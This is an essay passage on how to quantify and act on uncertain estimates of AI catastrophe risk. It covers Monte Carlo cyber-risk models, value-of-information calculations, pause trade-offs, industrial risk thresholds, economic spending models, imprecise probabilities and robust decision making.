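More recent quantitative models mostly deal with narrower harms than existential catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, experts give a most likely value and an interval for the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values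 that fit these estimates and multiplies them. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves the correlations that Bates's method removed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. It reported expected yearly losses, with bars showing the middle half of the simulated results. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In that scenario the mean lay above the bar, so at least three-quarters of the results were below average, as one would expect when a few very large losses pull up the average. The uncertainty generally grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

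Even wide ranges leave out some uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they set the chance that an attack succeeds by a route outside the model to zero. They also don't account for more attackers trying once attacks become more likely to succeed. They expect the method to underestimate risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, which is a serious limitation when applying it to catastrophes.

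In the other eight scenarios, language models playing the part of experts estimated AI's effect, which may make the results look too certain. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, and the humans' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. Kauk found a similar pattern for existential risk, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points among the language models' answers and 23 among AI researchers'. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is poor evidence that their estimates are accurate.

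Modelers of biological attacks have even less data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends the same kind of simulation for these attacks, but notes that expert panels have to supply the crucial numbers because so few attacks have occurred.

Researchers still have no agreed way to state the uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods are state of the art, although the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for such methods. Most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios in words and leaves the uncertainty implicit.

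Jackson and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The first is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which others, with probabilities attached. It can represent correlations and incorporate new evidence, but experts have to supply many more numbers, and they find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. The second is to report a broad band, such as 1% to 10%, instead of an exact probability. This would avoid false precision, but that band would not distinguish Carlsmith's original 5% from Bates's 1.6%.

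## When a wide range changes a decision

If a government must choose now, will never face the same choice again, and wants the best result on average, its best decision depends only on the mean of the probability range, not its width. The width matters if the government can learn more before it commits, or if many AI systems share the same unknown risk.

### The threshold for a single choice

Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk p, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L. The precaution makes the total smaller if:

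p > C / (rL)

For example, a precaution that costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss has a threshold of 2%.

The expected loss is proportional to p, so someone who is unsure of p needs only its mean to calculate the loss. One official may be certain that the risk is 5%, while another gives 86% probability to a risk of 1% and 14% to a risk of 30%, which also averages about 5%. Both should pay, and both should expect a net gain of about $15 billion. Some decision rules don't average risks this way, but anyone who accepts the averaging can ignore the width of the range here.

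But people can disagree about how to compute the mean. Two ways of averaging the medians from the 2023 debate gave 10.1% and 1.7%, on opposite sides of the 2% threshold. The precaution may also work worst where the risk is highest. This could easily be true of AI, since safety methods probably work badly in a world where advanced AI is very dangerous. If the precaution removes half of a 1% risk but only a tenth of a 30% risk, the second official should expect it to save about $8.5 billion, less than it costs.

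### When it pays to learn first

Now suppose the risk is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability, and the threshold is 5%. The mean risk is 10.5%, so acting now is worthwhile, with a net gain of 5.5% of rL. If a study first revealed the true risk, the government would pay only in the 20% case. It would then gain 15% of rL half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 7.5%. The value of information is the difference, 2% of rL, because half the time the government avoids spending 5% of rL for a benefit of 1%.

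The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. All the figures are percentages of rL.

| Threshold | Best choice now | Learning first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% (act) | 10% | 0 |
| 5% | 5.5% (act) | 7.5% | 2% |
| 10.5% | 0 (either) | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 15% | 0 (decline) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0 (decline) | 0 | 0 |

Information about the risk is useful only if the threshold lies inside the range, because otherwise no answer could change the decision. A cheap precaution with a threshold of 0.5% is worth buying whether the risk is 1% or 20%, so there is no point in arguing over which is correct. A narrower range can also leave the threshold outside it. If the risk were either 9% or 12% instead of 1% or 20%, the mean would still be 10.5%, but a study would be worthless at a threshold of 5%.

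These figures are for a study that settles the question, and few real studies would. In the 2023 debate, neither group's median crossed 5% after eight weeks of argument, so with a decision threshold of 5%, the typical member of each group would have made the same decision before and after.

### When many systems share one unknown risk

Being unsure of a probability that averages 10% doesn't change the chance that a single AI system fails, but it can change the chance that at least one of ten does. If each of ten systems has a known, independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But suppose the ten share a design, and nobody knows whether it gives each system an independent 20% chance of failing or no chance at all. If both possibilities are equally likely, each system still has a 10% chance of failing, but the chance of at least one failure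 is half of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 45%.

The expected number of failures is one in both cases. With a shared risk, failures are concentrated in scenarios where the design is bad, so the chance of three or more is about 16%, compared with 7% for independent risks. A shared risk is therefore better if a single failure would end everything, and worse if society can cope with one or two failures but not several at once.

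When systems share a risk, people can also learn about it from how earlier systems perform. After five systems have run without failing, the probability that the design is bad falls from 50% to about 25%, and the risk for the sixth system falls from 10% to about 5%. If the risk were known to be 10% for each system, five successes would not change the estimate. One failure would prove that the design was bad, but people could act on that knowledge only if they survived the failure.

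### Irreversible choices and the cost of waiting

The ability to wait is valuable mainly when a decision is hard to undo. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, summarizes the standard result from economics that a firm should generally require more than a small expected profit before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff. The extra expected profit has to make up for losing the chance to learn more before committing.

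Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Releasing a system that nobody can control would be irreversible, but a delay that lets a rival country take the lead might be too. The argument supports postponing whichever step is harder to reverse. A government can usually repeal a rule more easily than it can recall a technology that has spread around the world, so the argument favors caution about the technology. Repealing the rule would not, however, recover the money already spent on complying with it.

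In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people find out about a technology by expanding its use. Learning by doing avoids delaying the benefits but risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous. The paper recommends that a regulator cap how fast the technology can grow and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. A company that stays below the cap can still stop at a lower level if bad news arrives.

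The catastrophe may happen while people wait. In the earlier example, learning first was better than acting at once by 2% of rL, assuming no catastrophe happened during the study. Suppose a fifth of the risk falls within the study period. Acting after the study then prevents at most 16% instead of 20%, and half of (16% − 5%) is 5.5%, the same as acting at once. If more than a fifth of the risk falls within that period, the government should act at once.

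Whether a pause in AI development is safe depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates "state hazard", the danger of using today's models, from "step hazard", the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Developing the same models more slowly doesn't reduce the step hazard unless people use the extra time to make the steps safer.

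Suppose today's models carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe a month, and taking the next step carries a 20% risk. Pausing for a year before that step adds about 2.4 percentage points of risk from today's models. If safety research during that year cuts the risk of the step to 15%, the total risk falls from 20% to about 17%, and the pause is worthwhile. If the research only cuts it to 19%, the total rises to about 21%.

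The crucial unknown is therefore how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan explores this with a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator allows an extra year and wants to keep the monthly risk to about 1%. By the end, safety research has to cut the risk of the final model about 57-fold. It can do this within the 30 months only if it is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. One plan starts with safety research alone, then repeats the normal course of development with a smaller share of a growing supply of computing power. This plan leaves an 8% risk if the research is just productive enough for it to work. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

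Waiting can also lead to more deaths from ordinary causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because people now alive will die of aging and disease unless medicine improves dramatically. Considering only those people, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But under many assumptions he prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). His conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations and on AI greatly extending life, so someone who rejects either assumption has little reason to accept such high risks.

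### Limits on risk in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have already set thresholds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) places the limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and regards anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Above the upper limit, it must act "almost irrespective of cost", according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn HSE document for inspectors of chemical sites. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes both thresholds as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

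The next table converts four estimates of AI risk into yearly averages, as if the risk were the same every year until 2100. For the 2023 groups, it treats an existential catastrophe as killing everyone, which slightly overstates the deaths.

| Who answered | Median risk by 2100 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, 2023 | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
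| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | 1 in 350 |

The width matters here because, by HSE's standard, the risk is intolerable at the two higher estimates, while at the two lower ones developers should reduce it as far as is reasonable. But even the skeptics' estimate is well above the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, so none of the four would justify doing nothing.

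HSE also proposes a limit that makes the disagreement irrelevant. Under it, an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000. The inspectors' guidance extends this to larger accidents by making the limit stricter in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, and the skeptics' estimate is more than ten million times as high. HSE did not design the rule for anything of this size, and warns that it may not suit even a burst dam. Still, the answer depends more on which limit is used than on whether the estimate comes from the skeptics or the concerned group.

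Some proposed limits for AI are far looser. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that each leading company should have to keep its existential risk below 1% a month. If three companies were at that limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk over 18 months would be about 42%. The group concedes in *How to pace the US frontier* that such a limit is enormously high in one sense, and contrasts it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Per hour, the AI limit is about 14,000 times as high. The group arrived at 1% by asking what the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, so the number reflects what it thought was feasible rather than how much risk it thought people should tolerate.

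AI developers mostly avoid setting limits on risk. Instead, they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and so use ability as a stand-in for risk (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that limits on risk are better in principle, but that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide anything alone. They recommend using limits on risk to help choose the capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. This makes daily decisions easier, but someone still has to judge how much risk each level of ability brings.

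### How much spending could the risk justify?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones values a life at $10 million, the figure US agencies commonly use. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. His main calculation of how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI gives no weight to future generations.

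Jones's baseline is a one-time extinction risk of 1% over ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67%. By comparison, the US economy lost about 4% of GDP in responding to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In an interview for Gilson (2026), Jones called his numbers "really shockingly large".

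The best level of spending is 23.2% of GDP if the ten-year risk is 2%, 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and nothing if it is 0.1%. With Jones's other baseline values, spending stops being worthwhile below a risk of about 0.24%. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade and the AI experts' 3% is about 0.4%. Under the model, the best level of spending would therefore be nothing on the superforecasters' estimate and more than 5% of GDP a year on the experts'. Counting one future generation as well would lower the cutoff to about 0.08%, still above the superforecasters' 0.05%.

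Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, with every value equally likely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he widened the range to 0–10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to about 13%. The wider range also has a higher mean (5% instead of 1%), so this comparison doesn't show that width itself justifies more spending.

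The 8.1% is the average of the best spending levels across runs, each chosen as if the government already knew that run's values. In practice, a government has to pick one level without knowing them. If the period is fixed at ten years, the best single level in Jones's model is about 12% of GDP. This is lower than the baseline 15.8% because nobody knows how effective the spending would be. The 0% to 2% range for the risk doesn't affect the best single level, since its mean is 1%, the same as in the baseline.

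Other economists have reached similar conclusions about a 1% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a planner in its model would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid such a risk.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers whether to use advanced AI at all. It calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The cutoff is 35% if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, and 4.9% or 1.9% under two assumptions that make it lose value faster. If AI also halves the normal death rate, those two lower cutoffs rise to 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives don't lose their value in the same way. So people who agree on a risk of 10% could still disagree about whether to go ahead.

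A small difference in the risk can also reverse the decision. In a simpler version of the model, where extra consumption loses value slowly, the best choice at a risk of 1% a year is to use AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2% a year, the best choice is not to use AI at all. These models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of Jones's work, adds the option of a pause and allows for economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

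### Pascal's wager and the humble cosmologist

The highest estimates strongly affect the mean. If 99 people put a risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 90%, the mean is about 1%, and nine-tenths of that comes from one person. If the threshold for acting is a mean of 0.5%, that person's estimate is enough to cross it, even though the other 99 estimates are well below it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes it dangerous to use expected value in AI policy. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any cost. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make the loss L so large that the threshold C/(rL) is almost zero, so preventing extinction always comes first. Even counting only people alive today, a 1% risk to billions of lives seems to justify vastly more spending and perhaps a halt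 to AI development. They think it unwise to base such decisions on guesses.

A thought experiment about a humble cosmologist shows how a mean can misrepresent someone's ignorance. A journalist asks him for the probability that our universe is a simulation that its makers will shut down. He has no idea, so he spreads his belief evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, and so on up to a 1% chance that it is between 10% and 100%. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his mean is 1 in 230, and the newspaper prints the mean. Suppose he could press a button that removes the risk but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If he goes by expected value, he should press it, though he has never seen evidence of a danger.

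One reply is that the cosmologist chose his numbers badly. Nine-tenths of the mean comes from the 1% probability he gave to a risk of at least 10%, and he probably doesn't believe that part. The cutoff at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is also arbitrary. If he had spread his belief over a thousand orders of magnitude, the mean would have been about 1 in 2,300, and he should have left the button alone. An even spread over orders of magnitude isn't a neutral way to express ignorance, and we shouldn't trust a recommendation that changes with an arbitrary cutoff. When a high mean for AI risk depends on one extreme estimate, it is likewise useful to check whether that estimate's weight is justified.

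Another reply is that the case for precautions against AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or huge future populations. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They agree that counting all future people goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today. Jones's model supports their argument, since a 1% risk to people now alive is enough to justify spending large sums. This addresses the comparison with Pascal, but not the objection that the 1% is a guess.

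Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high, and that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also maintain that restricting AI would make things worse, but it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The cosmologist's 1% could also justify a modest study of the danger before anyone acts on it, which is much easier to defend than a dangerous button.

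Drastic measures usually have dangers of their own, which belong in the calculation. If a measure removes a fraction r of a risk p but adds a risk q of an equally bad outcome, it makes people safer only if rp is greater than q. A treaty that countries enforce by threatening war might halve a 1% risk from AI. It would still make things worse if it added more than a 0.5% risk of an equally destructive war, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk either.

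## Deciding without a single probability

An expected-value calculation needs a single probability of catastrophe, or at least the mean of a weighted range. Some philosophers and decision theorists think that a person with poor evidence shouldn't have either, and can instead hold a set of probabilities, such as every value between 0.1% and 20%, without assigning them weights. Equal weights would produce a mean of about 10%, but this person hasn't assigned even those, so there is no mean to use in the calculation.

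In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) explains the appeal of this idea before arguing against it. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary, and a better computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin. By contrast, if a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of several thousand tosses, 83% is clearly the right probability of heads on the next toss. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The evidence about AI catastrophe is much more like the evidence about the bag than the evidence about the coin.

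### Ellsberg's urns and the worst-case rule

People often behave as though they have no single probability. Imagine an urn with 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second urn also has 100 balls, each black or red, but you don't know how many of each. You choose an urn and a color, draw a ball, and win $100 if the color matches. Many people don't mind which color they bet on, but prefer the first urn either way.

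No single probability can explain this. If they prefer the first urn for black because they think the second has less than a 50% chance of giving black, they must think it has more than a 50% chance of giving red, and should prefer it when they bet on red. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argued that many reasonable people choose like this deliberately. Even Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice these preferences violate, chose this way when asked.

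Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) suggest in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that people consider a set of probabilities for the second urn and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the chance of black could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either color has an expected value of $30 at worst, compared with $50 for the first urn. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule.

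One of their conditions is that a person who likes two options equally should like a mixture of them at least as much. With the second urn, you could hedge by tossing a fair coin to choose your color, which would make your chance of winning 50% whatever the urn contained. This condition is reasonable for a cautious gambler, but the proof doesn't show that a government should be equally cautious.

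Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20%, and the catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units. A restriction on AI development would halve the risk but cause a loss of 2 units. The expected loss is between 0.1 and 20 without the restriction, and between 2.05 and 12 with it. The restriction lowers the worst-case expected loss from 20 to 12, so a government following the rule should restrict AI. It would make the same choice if it were certain that the risk was 20%, because the low end of the range doesn't affect the choice.

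The rule favors restriction here only because catastrophe is the one uncertain loss. Suppose the restriction could itself cause a loss of anywhere from 2 to 15, since it might delay medical advances or let a less careful country take the lead. The worst case with the restriction is then 15 + 10 = 25, compared with 20 without it, so under the rule the government should leave AI alone. The decision changes once the highest possible loss from the restriction exceeds 10.

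It also matters which costs can occur with which risks. Perhaps the restriction could cost 15 only if AI is nearly harmless, because it would then be holding back something very valuable. The restriction's worst expected loss is then 15.05, and the government should restrict AI after all. People can therefore agree on both ranges, follow the same cautious rule and still reach opposite decisions.

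Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that the worst-case rule gives extreme probabilities too much influence. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee whose members each have a different probability. Under the rule, the member most pessimistic about an option determines its value. A government would have to decide whether to include Yampolskiy's 99.99% in the set, and that choice alone could determine its policy.

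A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. If restricting means a loss of 2, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 4%, so with a range of 0.1% to 20% the rule allows both restricting and not restricting. This rule gives the extremes less influence, but it provides no guidance when people most need it.

### Refusing a sure gain

Elga objects that people without a single probability can turn down free money. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone offers you A and then B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, and you learn nothing about the weather in between. If you accept both, you gain $5 whether or not it rains.

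Suppose your probability of rain is anything from 10% to 80%. The expected values are:

| Choice | If rain is 10% likely | If rain is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |

If you apply the worst-case rule to each bet separately, you refuse both and lose the sure $5. A person with a single probability would always accept at least one, because A is worth accepting if rain is less than 60% likely and B if it is more than 40% likely. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person must have a single probability for everything.

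He considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to you, but if the evidence is too poor to support an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could support an exact price. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, so that refusing A commits you to thinking rain at least 60% likely. But refusing a bet gives you no evidence about the weather.

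You could also plan to accept B whenever you refuse A. Elga replies that for someone who cares only about money, B offers the same gains and losses whether or not A came first, so an earlier refusal shouldn't affect the choice.

But you can keep the worst-case rule and still get the $5 by looking ahead. If you have accepted A, you will accept B too, because accepting it guarantees you $5, while refusing it leaves you with a bet whose worst expected value is −$5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B and gain nothing. You therefore accept A, since $5 is better than nothing. The rule leads you to refuse both only if you judge each bet as if the other didn't exist.

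Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Sud (2013) agrees in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* that a suitable rule can handle these two bets, but presents a more complex puzzle that is harder to avoid, so the objection may survive in another form.

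Governments can make the same mistake with policies. Limits on AI look bad if AI proves safe, and public investment in AI looks bad if AI proves dangerous. A government that judged each policy by its worst case might reject both, even if combining them would do well either way.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn would keep the evidence for a catastrophe separate from the evidence against it. An expert gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. In Lohn's example of a partly hidden die, the three numbers for rolling a star are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

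He uses a murder trial to illustrate how Belief differs from probability. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard. This gives the jury 80% Belief in his guilt. The other 20% only means that the testimony may be worthless, which isn't evidence that he is innocent.

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of an AI catastrophe and another is 20% certain. To combine their views, we need to know what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

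If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. The combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1.

If the remainder is evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.03 for agreement that it will happen, 0.68 for agreement that it won't, and 0.29 for conflict. Yager's rule, one standard way of combining evidence, treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.

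The same two percentages can therefore produce a Belief of 0.32 or roughly a tenth of that. Surveys that collect only p(doom) can't distinguish the two cases. Lohn sensibly recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that one won't.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts were each 15% certain and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80, even though none of them had much evidence. AI experts read many of the same papers, so either rule would count the same evidence repeatedly.

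For experts who draw on shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. In one example, he treats the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe but considers both experts only 30% reliable, which lowers their Beliefs to 0.045 and 0.06. Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 0.078, higher than either expert's, while pooling gives 0.052.

Turning the three numbers back into a probability is harder. Lohn divides the certainty that something will happen by the sum of that certainty and the certainty that it won't, leaving out ignorance. For the die, this gives (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3, while splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives 5/12. Either answer is acceptable for a die, but Lohn's formula fails when there is no evidence on one side. For the expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% ignorant, it gives 0.15/0.15, a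 probability of 100%, while splitting the ignorance gives 57.5%.

This weakness affects his account of why people disagree about AI. He shows that skeptics with a probability of 0.1% and concerned experts with a probability of 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The skeptics would have much more evidence against it and much less ignorance. But if you split the ignorance equally, the probabilities in his example become about 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the experts. Someone could then reach 0.1% only by claiming to have almost no ignorance.

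Splitting ignorance equally isn't neutral either, since it gives a probability near 50% to anything we know almost nothing about. Lohn acknowledges that the methods of combining evidence can produce strange and varied results, and says his main aim is to communicate risk better rather than to estimate it more accurately. His two extra questions help communicate risk even if nobody converts the answers into a probability.

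### Policies that do tolerably well in many futures

Robust decision making, a method developed at the research organization RAND around 2000, starts from policies instead of probabilities. Analysts use it under "deep uncertainty", when they can list plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is. They test each policy in many simulated futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them, even if it is rarely the best.

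Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert first built a simulation in which people with different preferences make choices about energy. They could estimate some inputs precisely, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization, but had only a range for others, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth. A search algorithm selected 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the plausible futures.

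They then varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. They found that combining the tax and the subsidy can work better than the tax alone if people's preferences differ and either the new technologies bring increasing returns as their use grows or people learn about them by adopting them. The combined policy was preferable if the probabilities of severe climate damage and of these departures from standard economics were both at least moderate. Decision makers could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities. The method's last step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails and revise the policy if necessary.

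The same approach applies to the restriction on AI. In one future, the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.1% and the restriction costs 15. In the other, the risk is 20% and the restriction costs 2. Suppose a lighter measure, such as compulsory safety testing, is also available and removes a quarter of the risk. It costs 3 in the safer future and 1 in the more dangerous one.

| Policy | Expected loss, safer future | Expected loss, dangerous future | Largest regret |
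|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.1 | 20 | 8 |
| Full restriction | 15.05 | 12 | 14.95 |
| Lighter measure | 3.1 | 16 | 4 |

In either future, the lighter measure is at most 4 worse than the best policy, though it is never the best itself. The worst-case rule would favor the full restriction, whose highest expected loss is 15.05. Someone who accepts any policy with a regret of at most 5 would choose the lighter measure.

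Testing policies this way may also suggest new ones. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood defenses, where a first round of analysis could lead planners to consider a new arrangement of walls.

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the method may rely on unstated probabilities. A policy's success in 90% of the simulated futures seems reassuring only if those futures are about equally likely, which the analysts said they didn't know. Adding many more versions of the dangerous future would change the percentage without changing anything about the real world. They think this problem may have an answer, but they also point out that the method's developers don't specify how much regret is acceptable, and that nobody has yet been able to observe whether the method improves decisions over the long run. For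 AI, the simulations would also need a reasonable model of how the technology could cause a catastrophe, and existing risk models are a weak basis for one.

### Must a government be able to justify the number?

Even a policy that does well in many futures may restrict people's freedom, and those people can reasonably ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't give an adequate answer if they rely on probabilities of AI extinction. Their argument has five premises:

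1. A liberal state should not restrict people because of contested beliefs that reasonable people could reject.
2. Restrictions on AI, such as limits on releasing models openly, take away freedom and cost some people much more than others.
3. A government that bases a restriction on a probability must therefore be able to explain that probability to the public, using an explanation from the forecaster.
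4. A forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgment backed by a good record.
5. None of these can support a probability of extinction from AI.

They conclude that governments should not use these probabilities to justify restricting AI. They do not object to companies or other private decision makers using them.

The argument for the fifth premise compares AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy global agriculture. For AI, forecasters have used past cases such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, which reveal little about whether people could control superintelligent AI. Theories that use the human brain to estimate how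 much computing power advanced AI needs don't address control either. A good record of forecasting elections wouldn't make someone a reliable forecaster of alien landings. It is also very hard to tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

This is a convincing case against treating any particular p(doom) as an established fact, but a less convincing one against restrictions. A decision not to restrict AI also implies a probability that reasonable people can reject, and those who reject it may be exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

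Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, so they leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. This presumption in favor of freedom makes sense for activities that mainly endanger the people who choose them, but it is much weaker when a company may endanger everyone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would make things worse has no more support from past cases, theory or a forecasting record than a high p(doom) does, so by their own standard a government couldn't rely on it. They could drop the claim and keep the rest of their argument, but they would lose one of their reasons for thinking that restrictions are a mistake.

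They compare forecasts of AI extinction to an unexplained 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody should take seriously. One reader of their essay changed the example so that we had reliable information that aliens would arrive in 20 years but knew nothing about their intentions. We would have no past cases to consult, but it would be foolish not to prepare. AI is closer to this second example, since companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people.

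A different comment on the essay strengthens its case: to justify a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would reduce the risk, and p(doom) doesn't provide this. We can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody intervenes. Such a baseline is difficult even to define for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of developing products. So people who agreed on a p(doom) of 5% could still disagree about whether a particular restriction would help.

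A government can avoid part of this problem by choosing measures cheap enough to be worthwhile at every probability in the set, although it still has to show that they would work. A long halt to AI development would cost far more, and people who would accept it at a risk of 20% could reasonably reject it at 0.1%. A government that proposes a measure like that will find it hard to avoid justifying the probability it uses.

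## What a forecast has to beat

A forecaster who can't explain a probability may still have a good record. To judge the record, you need to score each forecast and compare the results with a baseline, which is a simple rule whose score the forecaster should beat. The same forecaster can look excellent against one baseline and ordinary against another.

### Two scores that reward honesty

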